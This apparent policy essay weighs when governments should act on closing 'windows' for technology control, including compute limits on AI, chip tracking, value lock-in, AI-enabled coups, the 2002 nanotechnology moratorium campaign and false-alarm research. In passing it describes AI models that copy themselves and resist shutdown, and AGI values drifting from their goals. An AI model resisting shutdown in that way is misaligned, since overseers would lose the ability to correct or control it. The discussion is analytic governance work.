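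The highest estimate, from a blog post by one of Barnett's colleagues, is for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly it becomes cheaper to repeat what another developer has already done. Followers can often learn from the leader's model, but they couldn't if the limit had stopped the leader from building it. The true figure under an effective agreement might therefore be well below 60, though nobody has been able to measure it.

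Governments could lower the limit as training came to need less computation, but the ability would eventually come within reach of clusters too small for anyone to monitor. In an example with invented numbers, the rules ignore clusters of up to 16 chips, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but runs at 40 per cent of that speed. A 16-chip cluster would then perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. It could produce an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today within a year of training once the computation required had fallen by a factor of about 500. That would take 5.7 years if the requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, and 1.5 years if it fell by a factor of 60.

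For this reason, Barnett thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research as well as on chips. If the research restrictions cut the yearly gain to a factor of 1.5, the hundredfold fall would take more than 11 years. He admits they would be hard to verify. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, but researchers can move abroad, and a government might refuse access to its secret programmes. Fairly few people can now advance the frontier, so rivals might notice if the best of them disappeared into a hidden laboratory. Interviews would help little if AI systems did the research.

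### Where the chips are

AI hardware is easier to control than the ideas behind it. Barnett cites data showing that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that most AI chips are in the United States. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share of AI supercomputer performance at over 80 per cent. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using memory and lithography machines from a handful of suppliers. New ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature, so Barnett expects new production to remain much easier to track than chips already sold.

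A limit on training fails if enough chips escape it to train one dangerous model, so locating a high percentage of chips may not be enough. If there were ten million AI chips in the world and governments had located 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would still be missing, which is the larger of Barnett's two figures for a frontier training run. He notes that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, although most remain in American data centres.

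Chips also reached China by legal and allegedly illegal routes in 2026. Barnett cites press reports that a technology company's co-founder was charged in March with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, and that in May the United States cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese firms. Legal sales leave records that inspectors could follow if China joined a future agreement, and Barnett thinks any workable agreement would have to start with the United States and China. Smuggled chips may leave no formal record, so even a cooperative Chinese government might have trouble finding them.

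In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan start from many of the same facts but give nearly opposite advice. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium in nuclear control. The basic techniques are widely known, and well-resourced rivals can match the most capable models within months. A single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo years of control. They would rather make society resilient by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

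Kapoor and Narayanan's point about months is a stronger objection to attempts to keep existing abilities away from criminals than to Barnett's agreement, which would also stop the leading companies and so leave rivals less to copy. Their point about a breakthrough applies to both. They also warn that controls would escalate until governments decided what research people could publish, and Barnett's regime would restrict research from the start. But their alternative mostly addresses people who misuse AI. Better security in hospitals would help against many attacks, but it wouldn't regain control of a model that could keep copying itself and adapt to attempts to shut it down.

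### A closing window with no visible end

Barnett concedes that his pathways have no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or how to measure whether a model could dangerously speed up AI research, and nobody knows what abilities a model will have until its developer trains it. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had crossed a threshold. He concludes that they should act early to keep the option of restraint.

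If restraint becomes harder every year and nobody can tell when it will become impossible, waiting for a clear signal is risky. That is a good argument for measures with few downsides. Barnett's immediate proposals include tracking chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and developing ways to check what a data centre is running. These would be useful even to governments that never halt AI development. Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency and audits.

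The same ignorance makes it harder to defend the claim that the window will close soon. Barnett shows that several trends point in a bad direction, but they are compatible with the window closing in 2028 or in 2045. Part of it may already have closed. He counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or if somebody could modify it to do so. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, coding agents at the company can already write and edit code on their own, sometimes entire files. Barnett treats current models as not meeting his definition, but he doesn't specify how much help is substantial. If a current model does meet it, his agreement would have to control the use of models from the day the agreement started.

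A warning about a point of no return is hard to refute if it gives no date, because supporters can attribute each uneventful year to good luck. They could make the claim more testable by publishing annual figures, such as the estimated number of chips outside known data centres, the computation needed to reproduce the previous year's best model, and the cost of buying enough chips to do it. These figures would not reveal the point of no return, but they would show whether restraint was getting harder.

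### How AI might preserve values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values or goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Institutions built on AGI could competently pursue those goals for as long. They argue only that this would be feasible, not that anyone would do it.

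Institutions now change partly because their founders die and later generations disagree about what they meant, even when the text of a constitution survives perfectly. Digital storage almost eliminates copying errors. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point before the next check. If the institution always restores the version that at least two copies share, an error can persist at that point only if at least two copies fail there. The chance of this is about three in a trillion, and adding more copies reduces it further.

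AGI could also solve the problem of interpreting a constitution. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, imagines an AGI that understands a constitution as its drafters did. Later AGIs would enforce the constitution, and officials could reload the original AGI from storage to check whether the enforcers had drifted as they learned. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and treating their answers as decisive. Digital beings would also not have to die, so old values would no longer erode as one generation replaced another.

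All this assumes that somebody can make an AGI reliably hold chosen goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. It may also be hard to stop the AGI's values from drifting without preventing useful thought. An AGI that can reconsider philosophical questions might reason its way to different values. If its guardians forbid such reasoning, they may find it harder to deal with new technologies, which often raise questions the founders never considered. A regime that stopped learning could probably survive only if it had no serious rivals.

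*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how a group might get rid of its rivals. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Obedient machines could replace them, and the dictator could keep replacing those machines with new copies of one perfectly loyal model. AI could also help identify dissenters. A single world government might be the most durable arrangement, because no outside competitor could defeat it.

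MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple model to show how a small lead could become overwhelming. An economy grows as e^(tⁿ), where *t* is time, and a leader follows the same path as its rival but is always ahead by a time *c*. The leader's economy is then larger than the rival's by a factor of

e^((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ)

If *n* is 1, growth is steady and the leader stays ahead by the same factor. If *n* is 2, growth keeps accelerating. With *c* equal to 1, the leader is then about 20 times larger than the rival at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2. The rival falls further behind in size even though its lag in time doesn't grow. This result depends on growth continuing to accelerate. If shortages of energy or materials slowed the leader first, the rival would start to catch up.

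MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider lock-in by agreement. Two governments might programme their automated armies to enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. This could help prevent wars, but it would remove the sort of revision procedure that made the ozone treaty successful.

Even supporters of the idea admit that the case for lock-in is incomplete. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his series and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". There is no historical example to check the claim against. Religions and constitutions have lasted for centuries, but mostly because people reinterpreted them.

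Nagar and Eaves make a more modest claim, which is easier to compare with history. They regard AI as a critical juncture in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, a shock that magnifies existing differences between countries. After the Black Death, for example, lords in Eastern Europe used their power to hold down workers' pay and serfdom grew stronger, while lords in the West did not and feudalism weakened. Nagar and Eaves expect institutions to diverge most if AI advances quickly and a few countries control it. Countries would then follow many different paths, some hard to leave, but no single set of values would last forever.

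### Which decisions could wait

If AI becomes far more capable than people and does what they want, it could presumably help them avoid a bad lock-in. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is a reason to leave some work until later. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for ways of altering human preferences, because both will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, when better AI advice is available.

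Some writers think protections against human power grabs have to be in place before the most advanced AI exists. An ambitious leader could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company, and would then control the more advanced AI that might have helped to restore the balance of power. Limits on loyal automated armies would therefore have to be set before such armies are built, as would rules for what an AI should do when, for instance, a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution.

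Other decisions are urgent because institutions are slow. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials need training, and some people now in office may still be in charge when superintelligence arrives. The unfinished pandemic agreement suggests that MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about treaties. They also want governments to set good precedents, such as rules on autonomous weapons and outer space, and note that the last major space treaty has barely changed in nearly 60 years. That example is less persuasive, because President Biden's AI order was also meant to set a precedent and lasted less than fifteen months.

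One argument is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to build advanced AI. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of gaining control of all the world's resources. A guaranteed 20 per cent share gives it the same amount on average without the risk of ending up with nothing. Most governments should prefer the guarantee, because the first fifth of the world's resources would be worth much more to them than the last. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share. This kind of bargain was no longer possible for nuclear weapons by 1946, because the United States already had the bomb.

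The winner could break such an agreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible would be very challenging, though they hope AI could help. Agreements within a country look more practical, because nearly everyone can oppose one-person rule before they know who might benefit, and courts and legislatures already exist to enforce the rules.

### AI as a normal technology

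Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view of the future behind both claims. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from product development, people's decisions to use the products, and the slower process of organisations changing to use them well. Invention can be very fast while the other stages remain slow.

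Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical evidence is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early figures for generative AI also suggested shallow use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but in their May 2026 essay Kapoor and Narayanan could still cite average economic growth and unemployment below 5 per cent as signs that AI was having ordinary economic effects.

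"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will bring change most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to recognise cases doctors had already found. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Society also gets repeated chances to respond. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, regulators added circuit breakers that pause trading. On this view, there will be many small windows of opportunity in different industries over several decades, and missing one will seldom be disastrous.

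The argument that AI will be adopted slowly is a strong reply to predictions that it will transform the whole economy at once, but a weaker one to Barnett, because a hostile government or a criminal group doesn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, so their argument about misuse rests on resilience and on whether new tools help defenders more than attackers. Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee that people can change course later, as the history of Stephenson's railway gauge shows.

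A would-be dictator might also skip the precautions that slow other users. Hospitals test software carefully because they answer to patients and regulators, but a leader planning a coup could accept an unreliable automated army if it worked for a week. Keeping power for centuries would require much greater reliability, so slow progress in real-world applications is stronger evidence against permanent lock-in than against a brief seizure of power.

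In the outline of his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan himself describes the normal-technology view as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". People who fear an intelligence explosion think a discontinuity is likely, so the disagreement is largely about this forecast.

### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, offers a further, sociological reason to doubt that AI would lead smoothly to a permanent outcome. He criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI as it takes over work, culture and government. He finds that they include plenty of feedback that worsens the loss of control but hardly any that counters it. In these scenarios, workers, voters, churches and rival companies seem to watch the decline without organising against it. He therefore considers the scenarios technologically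 deterministic, meaning that they treat society as if it merely reacts to machines.

Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could redirect events. When one group mobilises for AI, another may mobilise against it. Some people become attached to AI systems, while others resist them because they feel pushed. Expectations can also affect events whether or not they are accurate, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore expects that the approach of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives.

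Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual decline and doesn't discuss Finnveden and colleagues or MacAskill and Moorhouse. His criticism applies only partly to their arguments, because a deliberate power grab already involves conflict and its planners would choose methods to defeat resistance. He also includes path dependence and lock-in among his own mechanisms. But organised opposition would make the period before lock-in much less predictable, and it might arise in the armed forces and AI companies whose cooperation a small group would need at first.

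The point about expectations is awkward for Barnett, who notes that governments expecting a future ban might stockpile chips while they still can, making the ban harder to enforce. A convincing public warning that the window is closing could therefore help close it. Such a warning could also persuade rival governments to start talks, and neither paper shows which effect would be larger.

### What would count as evidence

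*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. The first two are whether simple trends still predict how well models perform and whether systems substantially improve themselves without human oversight. The other three are whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether law, education and the labour market adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

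The tests are useful mainly because people can agree on them before seeing the results. Makrehchi also argues that history contains no true singularities, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed. That record is weak evidence against permanent lock-in because lock-in could happen only once, as Ord pointed out in the debate over the most influential time in history.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had moved people towards their view, since one product should not change anybody's opinion about the whole course of AI. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not convince people of the opposite. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger in advance, such as the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. If the pace of research then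 barely changed, the normal-technology view would gain a good deal of support, while a sharp and sustained acceleration would support MacAskill and Moorhouse's view.

A reliable measurement of how fast training becomes cheaper would be the most informative evidence on Barnett's claim. A figure near 3 would leave governments several years to build a system of control, while a figure near 60 would suggest that a limit on computation could hardly stay effective for longer than it took to negotiate. A successful trial in which American and Chinese inspectors verified what each other's data centres were running would be good evidence that the window is wider than he fears. If investigators found a frontier-scale model trained entirely on untracked chips, the window would be much narrower, or already closed.

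Some of the steps towards values lasting a million years are observable, even though the outcome is not. Researchers could test whether an AI system keeps its original goals through years of retraining and new tasks. If small changes kept accumulating despite regular checks against the original, that would be strong evidence against Finnveden and colleagues' argument. So would the fall of a dictator who had replaced most of his soldiers and police with obedient machines. If such a dictator stayed in power for twenty years, that would be weaker evidence for the argument, since several dictators have lasted that long with human soldiers.

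## What it costs to misjudge a window

Governments and campaigners can misjudge a window in at least four ways, though people who warn of a point of no return, such as Barnett, mostly fear that governments will restrain AI too late. They can act on an opening that doesn't exist, as campaigners against nanotechnology did in the early 2000s. They can use a real opening for the wrong measure, as the US government probably did in 1953 when it chose to build a light-water power station before comparing more designs. They can miss a real opening, as Britain's Parliament did around 1830 when it set no rule on railway gauge, though one would have affected very little track. And they can wrongly believe that a chance is the last, as anyone did who gave up on a Californian AI law after the 2024 veto. The governor signed a milder law a year later.

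Nobody can guard fully against all four, because a government that tries never to miss a window will act on more false ones, and waiting for certainty will make it miss some real ones.

### The call for a nanotechnology moratorium

Nanotechnology is the making and use of structures up to about 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. At this scale a familiar substance can change colour, become stronger or react more readily, partly because more of it is on the surface.

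ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002) was an early call for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. ETC, a Canadian campaign group that had worked mostly on biotechnology for 20 years, asked the heads of state due to meet at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg that August to declare the moratorium immediately and begin a global review of the materials' effects.

Its evidence came from scientists who supported the technology. In March, researchers from Rice University had told the US Environmental Protection Agency that nanoparticles built up in the livers of laboratory animals and that living cells absorbed them. One of the researchers, Mark Wiesner, asked whether carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of pure carbon, might be "the next asbestos", since they have a similar needle-like shape. He didn't think they were much of a threat yet because they clumped together,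 but chemists were working on ways to separate them.

ETC had also found a gap in the rules. American regulators had treated nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen as a grade of an ingredient they had already approved, although the nanoscale particles are transparent and the larger ones are opaque.

The campaign soon became more ambitious. In January 2003, ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) complained of "an almost-total political and regulatory vacuum". According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), ETC now also wanted to halt all research on molecular manufacturing, which would use tiny machines to build things atom by atom. In April, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) argued for a mandatory moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles and cited two new studies in which nanotubes damaged the lungs of mice.

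Meanwhile, the public was hearing about "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which self-copying machines consume everything around them. Michael Crichton used the idea in his novel *Prey*, as Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* recounts. Prince Charles's concerns about nanotechnology then put it on front pages around the world, according to ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince*.

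Kevin Ausman, who helped run a nanotechnology centre at Rice, told the Taipei Times (2003) that ETC was the first group outside science to address the toxicity of nanomaterials. But he was dismayed that it also warned of dangers he considered science fiction. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, argued in a statement on Nanotechnology Now that a global shutdown would drive research underground. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* objected that ETC's director, Pat Mooney, wanted to delay technologies that he believed could end hunger and disease.

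In June 2003 the British government asked the national academies for science and engineering, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, to study nanotechnology. Thirteen months later, in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), they concluded that almost all the worry about health concerned free nanoparticles and nanotubes, rather than those fixed inside a material. People were still exposed to the free kind only in some workplaces and through a few cosmetics. The academies found no evidence that anybody would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future, and saw "no case for the moratorium".

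The academies nevertheless accepted much of ETC's complaint. They wanted regulators to treat the nanoparticle form of a chemical as a new substance, and scientific advisers to assess such ingredients before companies put them in consumer products. They also wanted a ban on using free nanoparticles to clean up polluted groundwater until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. ETC Group replied that, given such bold recommendations, the academies seemed to have rejected a moratorium more for political than scientific reasons. By November 2004 ETC had narrowed its target to food and drink containing manufactured nanoparticles, according to a statement on Indymedia UK (2004).

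ETC correctly saw a gap in the rules but misjudged the chance of filling it. A global moratorium needed the consent of governments that were funding the research, and even in April 2003 ETC could report only that a few of them were beginning to consider some aspects of regulation. The technical window wasn't about to close either, since the academies could still recommend safeguards two years after ETC called for the moratorium, before many people had been exposed. A rule in 2002 that covered only free nanotubes might have been feasible, so ETC's mistake was partly its choice of measure.

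The broad target may have come from the word "nanotechnology". Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people often group very different activities under one name and then debate the name. Rules aimed at the whole category are likely to cover harmless work and miss some dangerous work. The academies preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because the activities had only their tiny scale in common.

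The moratorium never came into force, so nobody lost the benefits that its critics wanted to protect. The campaign may even have done some good, since the British study followed within months, though the order of events doesn't prove a connection. Acting on a false window does far more harm when the attempt succeeds.

### A simple act-or-wait calculation

An invented example shows how these errors trade off against one another. Let *p* be the chance that a window is real, *G* the gain from using it, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *r* the chance of an equally good opening later. Acting now is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Waiting is worth *prG*, because it pays only if the window was real and another one comes. Acting now is therefore better when

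p(1 − r)G > (1 − p)L

which is the same as

p > L ÷ (L + (1 − r)G)

With *G* set at 10, the window has to be at least this likely to be real before acting makes sense:

| Chance of an equally good later opening (*r*) | Required *p* if *L* is 2 | Required *p* if *L* is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 80% |

Someone who believes this is the last chance takes *r* to be zero and, with *L* at 2, will act when *p* is as low as about one in six. If another opening is in fact 90 per cent likely, they should act only when *p* is at least two in three. Suppose *p* is 0.4. Acting is then worth 2.8 and waiting 3.6, so wrongly believing this is the last chance loses 0.8. Waiting for a second chance that never comes loses the whole 2.8. With *L* at 4, the first mistake is worse, losing 2.0 against 1.6, so neither acting now nor waiting is safer in general.

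Most disputes over timing depend on *r*, which nobody can measure directly. In their account of Collingridge, Genus and Stirling point out that experience with similar decisions can prevent big mistakes even when people know little about the technology itself. Parson describes some of that experience. He finds that where the cause of a harm is well understood, supporters of control often lose the first round or two but have the advantage later, because the harm becomes harder to call trivial as the activity grows and engineers show that controls are affordable. Car exhaust followed this pattern, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. For such risks *r* is probably high. Parson adds that the pattern counts as a success only if the environment can absorb the harm in the meantime without a sudden collapse.

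The calculation leaves out what a government might learn by waiting. Suppose a delay would let it choose a better measure, worth 12 instead of 10. If *r* is 0.5, the required *p* rises only from 29 to 33 per cent. But if *r* is 0.9, waiting is worth 10.8*p*, which is more than acting is worth even if the window is certain to be real.

It also assumes that a later gain could make up for any loss. If missing the window means a catastrophe nobody recovers from, an average over good and bad outcomes is a poor guide, and no later opening can be as good. An irreversible rule can make *L* far larger in the same way.

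Finally, acting now may change *r*. California's failed bill of 2024 seems to have made the next one easier to pass, which is a reason to try early. But Leicht argues that safety advocates lose credibility when they warn prematurely, which is a reason to hold back. Evidence on false alarms can help show how serious that loss is.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on false alarms, because forecasters issue many of them and soon find out which were right. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties in places with different false-alarm ratios, allowing for the strength of each tornado and how much notice people had. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher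 and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. These are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people had ignored warnings, rather than observing them do so.

Surveys of what people did after warnings have had mixed results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed 804 people in counties that had received warnings, within a month of each event. A county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted whether people took protective action but not how common they thought false alarms were, so it is hard to say how the alarms affected them.

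Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in four online surveys and found no link between the actual ratio of false alarms to warnings and protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. But for about 30 per cent of participants, every recent warning in their county had been false, so there may have been too little variation between participants to detect an effect.

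Forecasters cannot simply issue fewer warnings either. Lim and colleagues note that the share of false alarms has fallen since 2012, but forecasters also catch a smaller share of tornadoes and give less notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* asks whether this trade-off has saved lives overall.

The evidence makes some loss of credibility plausible, but nobody knows how large it would be for warnings about technology. A household hears repeatedly from one weather service and soon sees whether its warnings were right. A minister, by contrast, hears about a new technology only occasionally, from people who disagree and may have something to gain, and may never learn whether the danger was real.

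Evidence also suggests that people warn too little. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never came. On a scale from 1 to 7, their willingness to warn averaged 4.56 if the public would know who they were and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

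Another study compared a 1 per cent chance of a storm killing 100 million people with a 99 per cent chance of one killing a million, so the expected deaths were about equal. Participants feared more blame for warning of the unlikely storm, and were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously. A separate group of 500 AI researchers also worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely major risk than for warning of a likely moderate one.

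These studies used imagined situations and found modest differences, so they can't show how many real warnings people withhold. The fear of blame does seem justified. Caviola and colleagues found that people, including judges and lawyers, thought a warning less justified if the danger had not materialised, although whether a danger materialises depends partly on luck. People blamed the warner less when the warning included the probability of the danger.

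*Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), which draws its lessons from the dispute over cold fusion, makes a similar case about scientists. Those who raise a novel danger risk disapproval for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views, but wrongly dismissing a real catastrophe would do great harm. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues against the belief that people get only one chance to raise an alarm. It favors scoring the record of everyone who makes predictions.

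Scoring warnings would be fairer than ridiculing them, but it would be a slow way to judge warnings about rare events. If somebody warns of ten separate dangers and each really has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, there is a 60 per cent chance that none will occur. If each has only a 1 per cent chance, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will. The absence of all ten is therefore only weak evidence that the warner exaggerated.

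### Who gains from urgency

A deadline attracts attention, which campaigners need. Mooney told Semiconductor Digest (2002) that he was astonished by the "swarm" of companies and regulators downloading ETC's first paper. Promoters also benefit when people expect rapid change. ETC took its forecast of a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market by 2015 from the US National Science Foundation, which funded research in the field. People could cite the same forecast to argue for a bigger research budget or for a moratorium. In 2026, AI companies that pressed for a quick federal law could also hope to avoid stricter state laws.

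Some people profit from delay. Parson describes work by Donald Ludwig and colleagues on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch the stock can sustain. People who earn money from fishing push officials to accept optimistic estimates, and the stock shrinks. A speaker's financial interest is therefore a reason to check their claim about timing, whether they argue for acting now or for waiting.

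Urgency also leaves less time to discuss the measure itself. ETC published its demand for a moratorium about three months before the Johannesburg summit. In the survey that the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering later commissioned, only 29 per cent of people in Britain said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 per cent could offer any definition. A moratorium that August would have taken effect before most people knew what it covered. Even at Asilomar, one expert complained that he hadn't seen the final wording.

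ETC could fairly answer that a moratorium gives people more time to debate a technology. It had also asked for a transparent global review, and it later warned governments against leaving the subject to meetings of experts. But people would still have less time to debate whether to adopt the moratorium.

### Ways to limit the damage

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This limits the loss from acting on a false window, but if the window was real, the law's protection may expire too. In the invented example, suppose the clause halves *L* to 1 but cuts *G* from 10 to 6. With *r* at 0.5, the required *p* falls only from 29 to 25 per cent. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee that legislators will reconsider the law. Congress has kept renewing its budget clause on edited embryos since 2015, although the science has changed a great deal. When renewal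 is contested, those still following the issue have the advantage, as the banks did after the financial crisis.

A review clause is milder, since the law stays in force during the review. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering wanted an independent group to check progress on nanotechnology after two years and again after five. Ministers published a response to all 21 recommendations in early 2005 (Hansard, 2005), but in 2006 the Royal Society was still urging them to involve independent scientists and social scientists more. A review changes little unless the reviewers, or somebody who has to answer them, can alter the rule. The parties to the ozone treaty had that power, and so did the NIH once it had a procedure for relaxing its laboratory rules.

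Lawmakers can also write a duty now that applies only when a measurement crosses a line, so they don't have to guess the right year. European chemical rules already required safety tests when production of a new substance exceeded a certain amount each year. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. The rules required no extra tests when an existing substance was produced as nanoparticles, and a threshold in tonnes suits such particles badly. The academies thought toxicity was related to surface area, and a tonne of round 10-nanometre particles has as much surface as 100 tonnes of 1,000-nanometre ones of the same material. They therefore wanted regulators to revisit the thresholds as evidence came in.

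Triggers for AI have a similar problem. President Biden's order used computing power, which is only a proxy for dangerous abilities. Testing a model's abilities directly would be better targeted, but testers could fail to draw out a dangerous ability, and developers would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold. Parson notes that researchers easily got round clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work because the laws set fixed boundaries in a changing field. He wants technical bodies to have some authority to move such boundaries, but concedes that this would take power from elected legislatures and raise questions about who holds the experts to account.

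A prepared draft lets a government use a short opening without improvising. Existing guidelines helped negotiators in this way after Chernobyl, and Chatham House wants similar preparation for an AI crisis. But a draft reflects the problem it was written for, and people who have worked on a remedy for years may apply it to whatever comes next. ETC had helped keep genetically modified products out of several markets before it turned to nanotechnology, which may be why a broad halt seemed the natural demand. A draft is safer if it contains several measures of different strength, so ministers don't have to choose between one drastic rule and nothing.

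Institutions take longer to build but are useful even if nobody can tell whether a window is real. Their staff can improve the estimate of *p*, and their work can make a later window easier to use. The academies proposed a British research centre on the hazards of nanoparticles, at £5–6 million a year for ten years, and a standing group to look for problems in other new technologies. Britain's AI institute has done comparable work on frontier models. The main weakness of such bodies is that they need funding even when nobody is alarmed, and independence from the field they study. In 2002, according to ETC Group, the US Environmental Protection Agency planned to spend no more than a tenth of its nanotechnology research money on possible harms. The Rice scientists who had raised the alarm worked at a centre whose stated aim was to build up nanoscience as a discipline, and a regulator shouldn't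 have to rely on people in that position to speak up.
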